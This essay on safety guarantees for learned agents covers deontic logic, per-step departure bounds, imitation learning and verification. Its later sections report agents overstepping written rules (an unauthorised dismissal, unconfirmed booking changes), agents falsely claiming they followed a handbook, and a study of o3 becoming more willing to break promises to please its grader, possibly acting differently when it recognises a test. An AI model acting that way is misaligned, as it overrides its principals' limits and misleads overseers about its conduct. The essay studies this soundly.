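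A breaking point also doesn't specify what an agent ought to do after it departs from its strategy. A full strategy contains instructions for every moment, including those the agent can reach only by mistake, but people usually state requirements as rules, which can leave those moments out. For example, "Do not fly over the playground" contains no instruction for a drone that is already there. A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that takes effect when another obligation has been violated.

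In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such obligations cause trouble in deontic logic. In his puzzle, four statements about a man, whom we can call Jones, all seem to be true:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

In ordinary English, these statements are consistent and none follows from the others. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, while the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic does not allow conflicting obligations, so the four statements contradict each other.

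Moving the "ought" in either conditional removes the contradiction but makes that conditional redundant. If the second statement becomes "if he goes, he ought to tell them", it follows from the fourth, because a conditional with a false condition is true. If the third becomes "it ought to be that if he does not go, he does not tell them", it follows from the first.

Branching time helps when the violation comes before the new duty. Once Jones has failed to go, none of the remaining histories contains the visit, and we can ask which of them is best. But Jones has to phone his neighbours before he sets out, when he can still go. This puts him in Professor Procrastinate's position. A possibilist says that he ought to phone and then go, and an actualist says that he ought not to phone because he would not go. Van Berkel (2023) notes in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* that a temporal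 language can handle some contrary-to-duty cases but not all.

### Why temporal logic is not enough

Many methods for safe reinforcement learning use linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false on single histories. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) examines how well LTL can express norms.

They first prove that no LTL formula can both mean "p is obligatory" and be true on exactly the histories that comply with that obligation. The negation of such a formula would mean "p is not obligatory", which no history can violate, so the negation would have to be true on every history. The formula and its negation would then both be true on any history that complies with the obligation.

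A designer can still describe the histories that comply with a norm. For "p is obligatory when q", they are those on which p is true whenever q is. This works for many norms, including ones with exceptions, but not for contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a well-known pair of norms: you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. They consider both full compliance, which requires an agent to violate no obligation, and weak compliance, which allows it to violate an obligation if it then fulfils the corresponding contrary-to-duty one.

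| History | Full compliance | Weak compliance |
|---|---|---|
| nobody is killed | yes | yes |
| a gentle killing | no | yes |
| a brutal killing | no | no |

The norms rank not killing above killing gently, and killing gently above killing in any other way, but an LTL formula can only divide histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Under full compliance, the duty to kill gently makes no difference, because nobody who complies ever kills. Under weak compliance, a gentle killing is as acceptable as no killing, so the duty not to kill has no effect.

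Weak compliance is reasonable when the second duty fully compensates for breaking the first, as lawmakers sometimes intend. Once an agent has violated "never kill", a strategy's guarantee, like an LTL formula, gives no reason to prefer one killing to another.

### The Merchant experiments

Neufeld and colleagues tested these ideas in a small game in which a merchant crosses a forest to reach a market. The merchant earns rewards for extracting, picking up and delivering wood and ore. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in the version they used.

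They compared LTL constraints with a normative supervisor that they had developed earlier with Guido Governatori. Before each action, the supervisor describes the current situation and the norms in defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. A theorem prover works out which actions comply. The supervisor filters actions much as a pre-shield does, but if no action complies, it allows those that are the lesser evil.

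In the first test, an environmental norm allowed the merchant to pick up at most one piece of wood. The merchant behaved the same way under the LTL constraints and the supervisor. It still cut down other trees, because extracting wood earned a small reward and the norm restricted only picking it up. When Neufeld and colleagues extended the norm to cutting, both methods limited the merchant to one tree.

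However, the LTL version had a hidden flaw. Its states did not record actions, so it described cutting as a change from being at a tree to being at a piece of wood. It would therefore also have stopped a merchant who already had wood from walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell with wood on the ground, but the map had no such cell.

The second test required a pacifist merchant to stay out of dangerous areas, but to negotiate by handing over its goods if it was in one. The map forced the merchant through one dangerous area and offered a choice about another:

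| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LTL, full compliance | the merchant cannot leave its home area |
| LTL, weak compliance | the most rewarding path goes through both dangerous areas |
| Normative supervisor | the merchant negotiates where danger is unavoidable and avoids it elsewhere |

Only the supervisor took both norms into account. But the shielding tool Tempest was still under development, so Neufeld and colleagues chose the LTL paths by hand from those that met the constraints instead of comparing two running systems. The game was also small and had no randomness. The tests are therefore better evidence of what the two kinds of specification can express than of how well agents would learn under them.

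The supervisor has its own weaknesses. It has to run a theorem prover while the agent is acting. Because it considers only immediate violations, it can also let the agent reach a situation where every action is a violation. It will then choose the least serious one, although better planning would have avoided the situation.

### Checking what the agent ought to do after a slip

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derive contrary-to-duty obligations from an agent's rewards. In the general form they use, if the agent ought to ensure A but A does not happen, it ought to ensure B next. For example, if a medicine cabinet ought to be full but is not, the agent ought to ensure that somebody places an order.

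They tested this on the windy drone by giving the checkpoint a high reward. The drone then has a duty to be at the checkpoint after its next move with probability at least 0.7. If it slips north towards the playground instead, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6, so that it can try again. To check this second duty, they forced the drone to move north and ran the strategic checker from the new state. The same method works for other duties by finding the states that would indicate a violation and checking what the agent ought to do from each of them.

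Value iteration finds an action for every state, so the checker can start even from a state that the agent entered by mistake.

The drone in the example does not disobey, though. A move succeeds with probability 0.7, so the drone fulfils its first duty as written by steering towards the checkpoint, even if the wind then blows it north. The check applies equally to such bad luck and to wrongdoing because it depends only on where the agent ends up.

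This is enough to specify duties to return to the strategy, but not duties to make amends. A robot that has broken a promise may owe somebody an apology, while another robot in the same room that has broken no promise owes nothing. If the state does not record the broken promise, the checker will assign both robots the same obligations. Designers who want an agent to have duties to make amends need to include its past violations in the state.

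### Why success and failure are not enough values

Horty gives each complete history a single value and argues that this also accounts for duties that follow a violation. Van Berkel investigates how many values are needed. In van Berkel's example, John and Paul ought to try to work things out. If they do, they ought to thank each other, and if they do not, they ought to get help from their friends. Using only the values zero and one, it is impossible to represent all these duties at once.

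We can see why with a single agent who ought to keep a promise:

| History | Value |
|---|---|
| keeps the promise, then thanks a friend who helped | 4 |
| keeps the promise, but does not thank the friend | 3 |
| breaks the promise, then apologises | 2 |
| breaks the promise and does not apologise | 1 |

Keeping the promise dominates breaking it. If the agent keeps it, thanking the friend is better than not thanking them, and if the agent breaks it, apologising is better than not apologising.

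Now suppose the only values are 0 and 1. Keeping the promise dominates breaking it only if every history in which the agent keeps it is at least as good as every history in which the agent breaks it. If a history with a broken promise has value 1, both histories with a kept promise must also have value 1, so the agent has no duty to thank the friend. If neither history with a broken promise has value 1, both have value 0, so the agent has no duty to apologise.

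van Berkel notes that zeros and ones would work if we assigned new values at each moment. But Horty considered it more natural for a history to keep the same value throughout, and in reinforcement learning, each run likewise has one total reward.

The result matters for designers who reward an agent only for meeting a requirement. If a drone earns 1 for a delivery that avoids the playground and 0 otherwise, it can no longer earn anything once it is over the playground, so it has no reason to leave quickly or even to finish the delivery. A smaller reward for leaving at once would give it a reason to do so.

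### Does one lapse predict another?

After a departure, we may also want to know what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently. *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto, 2020) adds such counterfactual statements to stit logic. Each agent has a default way of choosing, which may come from a habit, a goal or a program, and an action is deviant if it does not fit that default.

In one of Canavotto's examples, David picks an opponent and bets on a coin toss. One possible opponent, Max, has a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, and always flips the one that makes David lose. David picks Max, bets on heads and loses. If he had bet on tails, he would still have lost. To work this out, we go back to the bet, change it, and let Max follow his usual rule.

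Maxine, the other opponent, has the same two coins but picks one at random. Suppose David bets on heads and she flips the coin with two tails. *Choice-Driven Counterfactuals* (Canavotto and Pacuit, 2022) compares two theories of whether he would have won by betting on tails. On the first, everything after the changed bet could go differently, so Maxine might have flipped the other coin. On the second, her choice stays the same because it was independent of his bet, so he would have won.

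These theories need something more when the agent has already departed from its default. Suppose Max also has a fair coin. David bets on heads, and Max flips the fair coin by mistake. It lands heads, so David wins. Canavotto considers four assumptions about what Max would have done if David had bet on tails:

| Assumption | Coin Max would flip | David's result |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake was a one-off | two heads | loses |
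| Max would make the same mistake | fair | may win |
| Max would make some mistake | fair or two tails | may win |
| Max no longer follows his rule | any of the three | may win |

We can't tell from the story which assumption is right. A momentary lapse would support the first, but if somebody had mislabelled the coins, Max might well make the same mistake again.

Game theorists have disagreed about a similar case. Alice can leave a game at once, in which case she and Bob get 2 each. If she stays, Bob can leave, and they get 1 each, or he can stay and let Alice choose again. She can then leave, and they both get nothing, or stay, and they get 3 each. Suppose Alice's strategy is to leave at the start but to stay if she ever gets a second choice, and she instead stays at the start. Robert Aumann assumes that breaking her strategy once has no effect on her later choices, so Bob should expect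 her to stay again and should stay himself. Robert Stalnaker replies that somebody who has acted irrationally once may do so again. If Bob thinks Alice would leave at her second choice, he should leave now and take 1.

Canavotto represents the disagreement by adding a relation of influence between choices. If a deviant choice at one moment influences a later moment, the agent who deviates at the first would also deviate at the second. Aumann assumes there is no such influence.

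Influence also means that a breaking point above 1 doesn't always protect an agent against a single error. π5 has a breaking point of 2 for B, but if taking K1 by mistake would also lead the agent to take K3 at m′, the first error is enough to put it on h1, where B is false.

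## Do learned policies stay within the admitted histories?

If learned policies never departed from the strategies that designers prove safe, it would make little practical difference whether we ignored an agent's lapses or counted them. For a real system, the difference between the two views depends on how often its policy departs from those strategies, and in what circumstances.

### Policies that rule nothing out

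Many neural networks choose an action by assigning each action a probability and drawing one at random. The usual formula, softmax, never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so such a policy, read as a strategy, permits every choice at every moment. It therefore admits every history in H(m) and surely guarantees only what is unavoidable. It also doesn't guarantee any other safety property with probability one, because every violation takes finitely many steps and so has a nonzero probability. A language model that draws each word from its full list of probabilities is a policy of this kind, and could in principle write any text.

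These policies can still differ greatly in how safe they are. Suppose one policy on the five-history tree takes K2 with probability 0.99 and another takes it with probability 0.5, and both choose K3 or K4 with equal probability if they reach m′. Both admit all five histories, as π3 does, and neither guarantees B. But B is false only on h1, which has probability 0.005 under the first policy and 0.25 under the second, so B has probability 0.995 under the first and 0.75 under the second. A designer who requires at least 0.9 should accept the first policy and reject the second.

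Designers can make some action probabilities zero again by having the agent always take its most probable action. The agent then produces far fewer histories, but these may include forbidden actions. If the network ranks a forbidden action first in some state, the agent will take it on every visit. A shield that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses prevents this, but then the guarantee comes from the shield rather than the learned policy. Without a shield, we have to ask how much probability the policy puts on histories outside the admitted set.

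### From one step to a thousand

Let ε be an upper limit on the chance that the policy departs from its specified strategy at any step, given that it has not departed before. The chance that it gets through T steps without departing is a product:

Pr(no departure in T steps) = Pr(none at step 1) × Pr(none at step 2, given none before) × … × Pr(none at step T, given none before) ≥ (1 − ε)^T

The steps don't have to be independent, because each factor already takes the past into account. A run without departures is the beginning of an admitted history, so it has not violated any safety property that the strategy guarantees. The strategy's sure guarantee thus becomes a threshold guarantee for the learned policy:

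| ε | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a policy's probability of departing is at most ε = 1/1,000 at each step, we can promise only a 37% chance that it never departs over a thousand steps. To promise 99%, we need an ε of about 1/100,000.

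The true chance of safety may be much higher, because many departures are harmless. A strategy with a breaking point of 2 stays safe after one departure. When ε is 0.001, the chance of at most one departure in a thousand steps is at least 0.74, assuming that ε also limits the chance of a second departure after the first.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the corresponding bound in the other direction. If an agent that has been safe so far has at least an ε chance of a violation at every safety-critical opportunity, its chance of surviving n opportunities is at most (1 − ε)^n. If the opportunities never stop, a violation is almost certain. Here n is the number of opportunities to do harm, not turns of conversation, so a long run with few dangerous moments may be safer than a short one with many.

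This conclusion can fail only if the agent's risk keeps falling. For example, if the risk were 1/4 at the first opportunity, then 1/9, then 1/16, and so on, the agent would have an even chance of never committing a violation. But a fixed policy that keeps facing the same situation has the same risk each time.

### Why average training error does not supply ε

Designers usually know a policy's average error on its training data, but using it as ε can give badly wrong results, even if the training data match the situations the policy will meet. Suppose the average error is 0.001 and each run has T = 1,000 steps, which makes one departure per run on average. If every run contains exactly one departure, the chance of a run without any is zero. If one run in a thousand consists entirely of departures and the rest contain none, the chance is 0.999. The average error establishes only that the chance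 of a departure during a run is at most T times that error, which here is 1 and so excludes nothing.

The policy may also meet a different mix of situations after training. Suppose a certain kind of junction makes up 0.1% of a car's training data, and the policy always gets it wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its average error on the training data is 0.001. On a route where this junction accounts for a tenth of all steps, the policy will make about 100 mistakes in 1,000 steps.

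*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) handles this mismatch with a coverage factor. To compute it, we divide the expected number of times each situation occurs in a run by that situation's share of the training data, and take the largest result. The expected number of errors in the run is at most this factor times the average training error. For the junction, the factor is 100 ÷ 0.001, or 100,000, and the bound correctly allows 100 errors. If the training data match the run exactly, the factor is T. If the run includes a situation that never occurred in training, there is no bound. The paper also proves that, in general, any such bound must depend on the length of the run.

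Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their shielded agents' policies without the shield and found that an error rate of zero in training may be just as uninformative.

### When errors compound

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for imitation learning, where a policy learns from recordings of an expert. If the expert follows the strategy that designers proved safe, the learned policy is no more likely to depart from that strategy than to ever do something the expert would not.

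The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded its loss in 2010. Let L be the average error on states the expert visits, H the number of steps and R the largest possible total reward. The policy's chance of making any mistake in a run is at most H × L, and a single mistake might lose the whole reward, so the policy loses at most R × H × L on average. If the reward is up to 1 per step, R equals H and the possible loss grows with the square of H. For example, if L is 0.001, the policy may lose an average of up to 10 of 100 points in runs of 100 steps, and all 1,000 points in runs of 1,000 steps.

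Ross and Bagnell showed with a three-state MDP that this bound is tight. A cloned policy that makes one mistake can reach states the expert never visited, and it hasn't learned how to get back from them. In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which lets the learner act and asks the expert what the learner should have done in each state it reached. The loss then grows only linearly with the horizon, provided that a single mistake adds little loss when the expert takes over afterwards.

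For many years, researchers took the quadratic growth as a reason to prefer such interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this growth came from earlier methods of training and analysis. They trained policies with the logarithmic loss, which is also standard for language models and penalises a policy according to how improbable it makes the expert's actions. They then measured the chance that the learner and the expert ever differ during a run, which for our purposes is the chance of any departure.

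This chance is the same whether we watch the learner's runs or the expert's. Until the first difference, they have taken the same actions and reached the same states with the same probabilities. The states the learner reaches by mistake therefore don't affect the calculation. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the method chooses among N possible policies and the expert's own policy is one of them, then n recorded runs give the following bound with confidence 1 − δ:

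Pr(any departure in a run) ≤ 8 ln(2N/δ) / n

The bound does not include the length of the run. With a million possible policies and 95% confidence, about 14,000 recorded runs are enough to limit the chance of a departure to 1%, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. The bound stays independent of run length only if N, the number of possible policies, does not grow with the number of steps, as when one network makes every decision. Foster and colleagues also tested a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer runs did not make imitation worse. In simplified experiments on language generation, the results mostly agreed but were less clear.

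This result is the best theoretical support for the hope that learned policies stay within the admitted histories, but it gives no usable guarantee for a large network. If we count every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters as a separate policy, the formula requires about nine trillion recorded runs. Networks often learn well from far fewer, but then we need other evidence that they rarely depart from those histories.

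The result also assumes that the learner can copy the expert exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners that cannot observe everything relevant, and concluded that this mismatch, rather than too little data, may be the more basic reason why errors grow with the horizon. For example, a blind agent cannot copy someone who toggles a switch only when the light is off, however many demonstrations it gets. DAgger performed best in every task. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) derives guarantees for whole runs when no available policy is exactly right.

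Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as in steering. The learner then almost never matches the expert exactly, so the size of each deviation matters. If an unstable system doubles any deviation at each step, one millimetre becomes about a metre after ten steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some continuous problems the error must grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the recorded demonstrations are arbitrarily long. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) responds by keeping the learning method and changing the conditions, either by having the policy commit to several actions at a time or by including states in the demonstrations that the expert would not normally visit.

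### Does the risk stay constant during a run?

Language-model agents now carry out tasks with hundreds of steps, and people often estimate their reliability by raising the per-step success rate to the power of the number of steps. At 99% per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls this calculation a useful null model but not an established law.

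The risk of a departure can depend heavily on what has already happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually got 90.5% of its edits to work, but only 57.2% after an edit had failed. We could therefore infer little about the chance of a second departure from a limit on the chance of a first, and we need to know the chance of a second if the strategy's breaking point is above 1.

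In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. These agents seldom recovered from an error, so the last third includes many runs that were already off course. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that ε rises with time. To estimate ε, we would have to look only at runs without an earlier error.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) made that kind of measurement for a simple task in which models had to keep waiting instead of eating something. For each of 20 simulated minutes, it recorded the risk of giving in among runs where the model had held out so far. The risk stayed low and almost flat for GPT-4o-mini, peaked in the first few minutes for Qwen3-235B, and rose early and again near the end for Llama-3.1-8B. The models are older and the task is a toy one, but the results show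 why a short test may give the wrong ε for a long run, since a five-minute test would have missed the second rise in Llama's risk.

Task length may also matter less than the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models over 23,392 runs. The average score for software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

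### Checking the network itself

Designers can try to prove that a network is safe instead of estimating how often it departs from a strategy. The proof is about the network's own policy, so the network doesn't have to follow the strategy they intended. For a small MDP, a program can keep only the actions the policy takes and check whether the resulting model is safe. Robots and vehicles have continuous states, so researchers use other methods for them.

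One is reachability analysis. The program starts with a set of possible states, calculates a larger set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats the calculation from that larger set. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the policy is safe for that many steps from every starting state in the model. The analysis doesn't rely on sampling, so it can't miss a rare case.

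The calculation can cause false alarms because it can include states the system can't reach. If a car's true positions after one step range from 2.0 to 3.0 metres, the program might calculate 1.9 to 3.2, and the next step starts from this wider range. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods often had large errors of this kind. If the calculated set touches the unsafe region, designers can't immediately tell whether the policy is dangerous or the calculation is too loose.

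*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines this forward calculation with a backward one, which finds the earlier states that could lead to a given region. *Closing the Loop* (2026) divides the problem into smaller cases to get tighter results. It explains that verifying a network together with the system it controls is now much harder than verifying the network alone, because it requires following both the network and the physics through many steps.

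Other researchers make the network easier to check. The controllers in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) divide their inputs into boxes and take a single action throughout each box, so a program can calculate where a whole box of states leads without tracing every value through the network. If the check fails, the method uses the failure to guide the repair.

When the system is noisy, designers can look for a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state. In outline, V is at most 1 where the system starts and at least β in the unsafe region, and on average it falls until the system reaches its goal. The chance of reaching the unsafe region is then at most 1/β, because otherwise the average of V would have risen above 1. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a second neural network to serve as V, and so proves that a controller reaches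 its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 0.99 when β is 100. This bound holds however many steps the system takes, whereas (1 − ε)^T shrinks with every step.

*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) lets V change over time. Its method can verify an existing controller or design a controller and its certificate together. Designing them together helps because existing controllers often fail verification. *Training with Hard Constraints* notes that designers may retrain a deep policy repeatedly without learning from the failed proofs what to change.

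These methods prove that some learned policies stay safe in a model. But the usual test problems, such as pendulums, cars and quadrotors, have two to about a dozen state variables. The state of a language-model agent includes everything it has read and written so far, and nobody has equations for what its users or colleagues will do next, so the evidence about such agents comes from tests.

### Agents with written rules

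Companies often give an agent a written policy and trust it to comply. This policy is the agent's specification, and breaking a rule in it is a departure. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. An agent passed only if it did everything the handbook required and nothing it prohibited. In July 2026, the best of 30 configurations, based on Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of trials. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the later leaderboard for the same test, on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, with 52.3%. Progress is fast, but the leader still gets something wrong in almost half of its trials.

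These failures include forgotten chores as well as forbidden actions, and allowing one mistake roughly doubled the leading scores in July. But some mistakes were serious. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. When a vice-president who was not one of them ordered the agent to dismiss somebody at once, GPT-5.5 did so in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one trial, it searched for authorisation from the two named people, noted that there was none, and dismissed the person anyway.

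Repeated trials show whether such failures are scattered or concentrated. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 customer-service and office-support tasks 20 times each, again with policies that limited what the agent could do:

| Model | Single trials passed | Tasks passed in all 20 trials | Expected if all trials were alike and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 0.03% |
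| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 0.0015% |

The last column raises the first figure to the twentieth power. Claude Opus 5's actual result was more than a thousand times higher because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It passed nearly half of all the tasks every time and averaged about 36% on the rest. Designers could use this to decide which tasks to give the agent. But 20 successes in a row are weak evidence for any single task, since an agent that failed 14% of the time would still pass all 20 runs about 5% of the time.

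An agent may also break rules it has read and understood. In Lee, Hwang and colleagues' *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule that the user had no authority to lift, so the right response was to stop and report. Across 12 open models, agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it appeared in an internal document. Telling the agent to see the task through, and reminding it whenever it stopped, raised this to 43.6%. When the user stated the same rule directly, agents broke it in 4.7% of runs without this pressure and 8.5% with it.

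Ignorance of the rules explains few of these violations. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure to finish, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 89% of a sample of these runs, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. The violation rates come from tasks designed to create a conflict, so they don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. They ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, which means training doesn't inevitably lead to frequent violations.

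An agent's compliance can depend on the people it deals with. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested an airline agent, using Claude Haiku 5.5, that had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The agent complied in all 50 tasks with cooperative simulated customers, but it made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs when customers told it to stop asking and just do it. A value of ε estimated from the first group would have been badly wrong for the second. In a further test, withholding the tools for changing bookings until the customer said yes eliminated unconfirmed changes, as one would expect from a shield.

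Tests that score only the final result miss many departures. In Sikaroudi's first run with impatient customers, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the final booking was correct. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in successful runs by a standard agent, 25.4% of changes to airline records and 47.6% of changes to retail records were made without a check that the policy required first.

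### Training that favours the grader

Departures may also follow a pattern that ordinary tests cannot reveal. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what the model does, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

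On the five-history tree, the strategies π2 and π5 likewise admit the same histories from m. They differ only at m′, which neither reaches unless something goes wrong, so we have to put the agent at m′ to tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues did something similar by changing what a model believed about its grader.

One experiment compared the behaviour of two copies of a model, each trained on a different set of invented articles, textbooks and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise that it was being tested.

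In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The models were two versions of OpenAI's o3, from earlier and later in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which they broke the promise:

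| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With more training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on the grader's perceived preferences. The same thing happened in a test about falsifying regulatory reports. In coding tests, the model also sided with the grader against users or developers more as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. In a separate experiment, a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests followed the grader's supposed coding preferences far more than the original did. The average difference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

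The o3 versions were intermediate products, and the strength of the trend varied between tests, so these figures are not departure rates for any model on sale. But they give a reason to doubt that good test results will hold under other conditions. If the later version believed that its grader rewarded honesty, a tester would see it keep about nine promises in ten, and could not tell from those runs that a different belief would reverse the result.

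More training may not fix this. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for breaking a promise, it may only learn that graders in such situations reward honesty. Its departures would then become rarer only where it expects a grader. A limit on ε that holds in every test might therefore fail in use, even on the same tasks.

### What would settle it for a given system

Designers can prove directly whether a fixed policy stays safe in a given model if the model is small enough to analyse. If the policy chooses actions at random, they need to know the probability of each action as well as which actions are possible, because two policies that admit the same histories can differ greatly in how safe they are.

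For a language-model agent, designers can count departures over complete runs instead of estimating ε. If about 300 runs contain no departure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs would contain one. At 1,000 steps per run, this takes about 300,000 steps. Showing that ε is below one in a hundred thousand would take about as many steps, but would also require assuming that the steps are independent and equally risky.

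The runs have to resemble real use, including impatient customers, conflicting orders and tasks that the agent cannot finish without breaking a rule. Somebody has to check each action against the strategy, because the final result can be correct even when the agent skipped a required step. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for this check. Panavas and colleagues found that in nearly every failed run, the agent confidently reported at the end that it had followed the handbook.

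Designers also have to find out whether the agent complies only because it expects somebody to check. Anthropic warns that failure rates from its own audits may not match those in real use, partly because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Designers could repeat the 300 runs with copies of the agent that hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. If both copies comply, reward-seeking is unlikely to explain the original result. If only one does, the 300 clean runs are evidence that the agent will comply only while it believes compliance is rewarded.

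## Does the model contain the histories that can really occur?

An agent can follow its strategy perfectly and still cause an accident if something happens that the model left out. For example, a gust could push the boat over the waterfall from a cell where its first shield let it wait.

This is why Müller treats a tree as a description of a situation rather than of the world itself, an approach he takes from Michiel van Lambalgen and Fritz Hamm. Context determines which further possibilities matter. For example, by everyday standards John was crossing the street when the bus hit him, but by stricter standards he was only running into the street.

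This suits Müller's purpose of explaining when we can say that somebody is doing something. Safety needs a stricter standard. Someone designing a nuclear power station has to consider earthquakes, which someone peeling an apple can ignore. Müller himself remarks that when outside influence spoils an action, the agent has misrepresented the situation, though excusably, but an excusable error can still hurt people.

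A guarantee carries over from a model to the world if the model admits every history that can really occur while the agent follows the strategy. The model can be much coarser than the world, as long as every real step has a counterpart in it and every dangerous situation counts as dangerous in it. The guarantee then carries over for the same reason that it covers strategies that admit fewer histories. Including an impossible history may make the agent needlessly cautious, but omitting a possible one can make the guarantee false. Designers who are unsure whether a history can occur should therefore include it, although if they include too many, no strategy will guarantee anything useful.

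### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Suppose a robot with a low battery has to reach its charger. It can use a ramp, which works with probability 0.96, or a door, which it has time to try twice. The door opened in 90 of 100 recorded tries. If each try succeeds with probability exactly 0.9, the door route works with probability 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, and is the better choice.

But a hundred tries leave the true probability uncertain. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a range that contains it with 95% confidence. A model with ranges like this is called an uncertain MDP. To find the best guaranteed chance of success, we work backwards through the tree, assuming the least favourable probabilities at every step:

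W(m) = the highest value, over all choices K at m, of the lowest value, over all probabilities P in the range for K, of the sum of P(m′) × W(m′) over every next moment m′

At the end of a history, W is 1 if the robot has reached its charger and 0 otherwise.

| Evidence about the door | Range for one try | Guaranteed chance by the door | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| none needed, probability assumed to be 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | door |
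| opened in 90 of 100 tries | 0.76 to 1 | 0.944 | ramp |
| opened in 900 of 1,000 tries | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.980 | door |

With only a hundred records, the cautious choice is the ramp. More data narrow the range and make the door worth using again.

This method can be too pessimistic when probabilities depend on each other. Suppose the robot must pass two doors in a row, with one try at each, and the doors share a power supply. The first opens with probability p and the second with probability 1.6 − p, where p is between 0.7 and 0.9. The robot gets through both with probability at least 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The step-by-step calculation assumes the worst for each door separately and gives 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, but it might lead a designer to reject a good route.

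The range also assumes that the door will keep behaving as it did in the recorded tries, which it may not if a hinge wears out. Every probability in the range concerns only whether the door opens, so the range, however wide, doesn't cover the possibility that the door closes on the robot and traps it. When a program compiles a whole model from recordings, as with the cart-pole, the model has the same limitation.

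### Stating what the environment has to do

Designers can instead write down what they need from the environment, just as the zero-accident claim for self-driving cars assumes that other drivers follow the rules. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, use the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot in an apartment whose doors open and close. The robot should keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. Requirements of this kind, called GR(1) specifications, have the form:

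If A1, A2 and so on each happen again and again forever, then G1, G2 and so on each happen again and again forever.

The A's are assumptions about the environment, and the G's are the robot's goals. In the usual method, a program looks for a strategy that satisfies the whole conditional whatever the doors do. Krishna and colleagues identify three faults in this method:

- The doors may behave like enemies. A door could open whenever the robot is far away and close as it approaches. The assumption would be true, but the robot could never get through, so no strategy would satisfy the requirement.
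- If a single door stays shut forever, the conditional is true no matter what the robot does. The robot may then stop cleaning altogether, including the rooms it can still reach.
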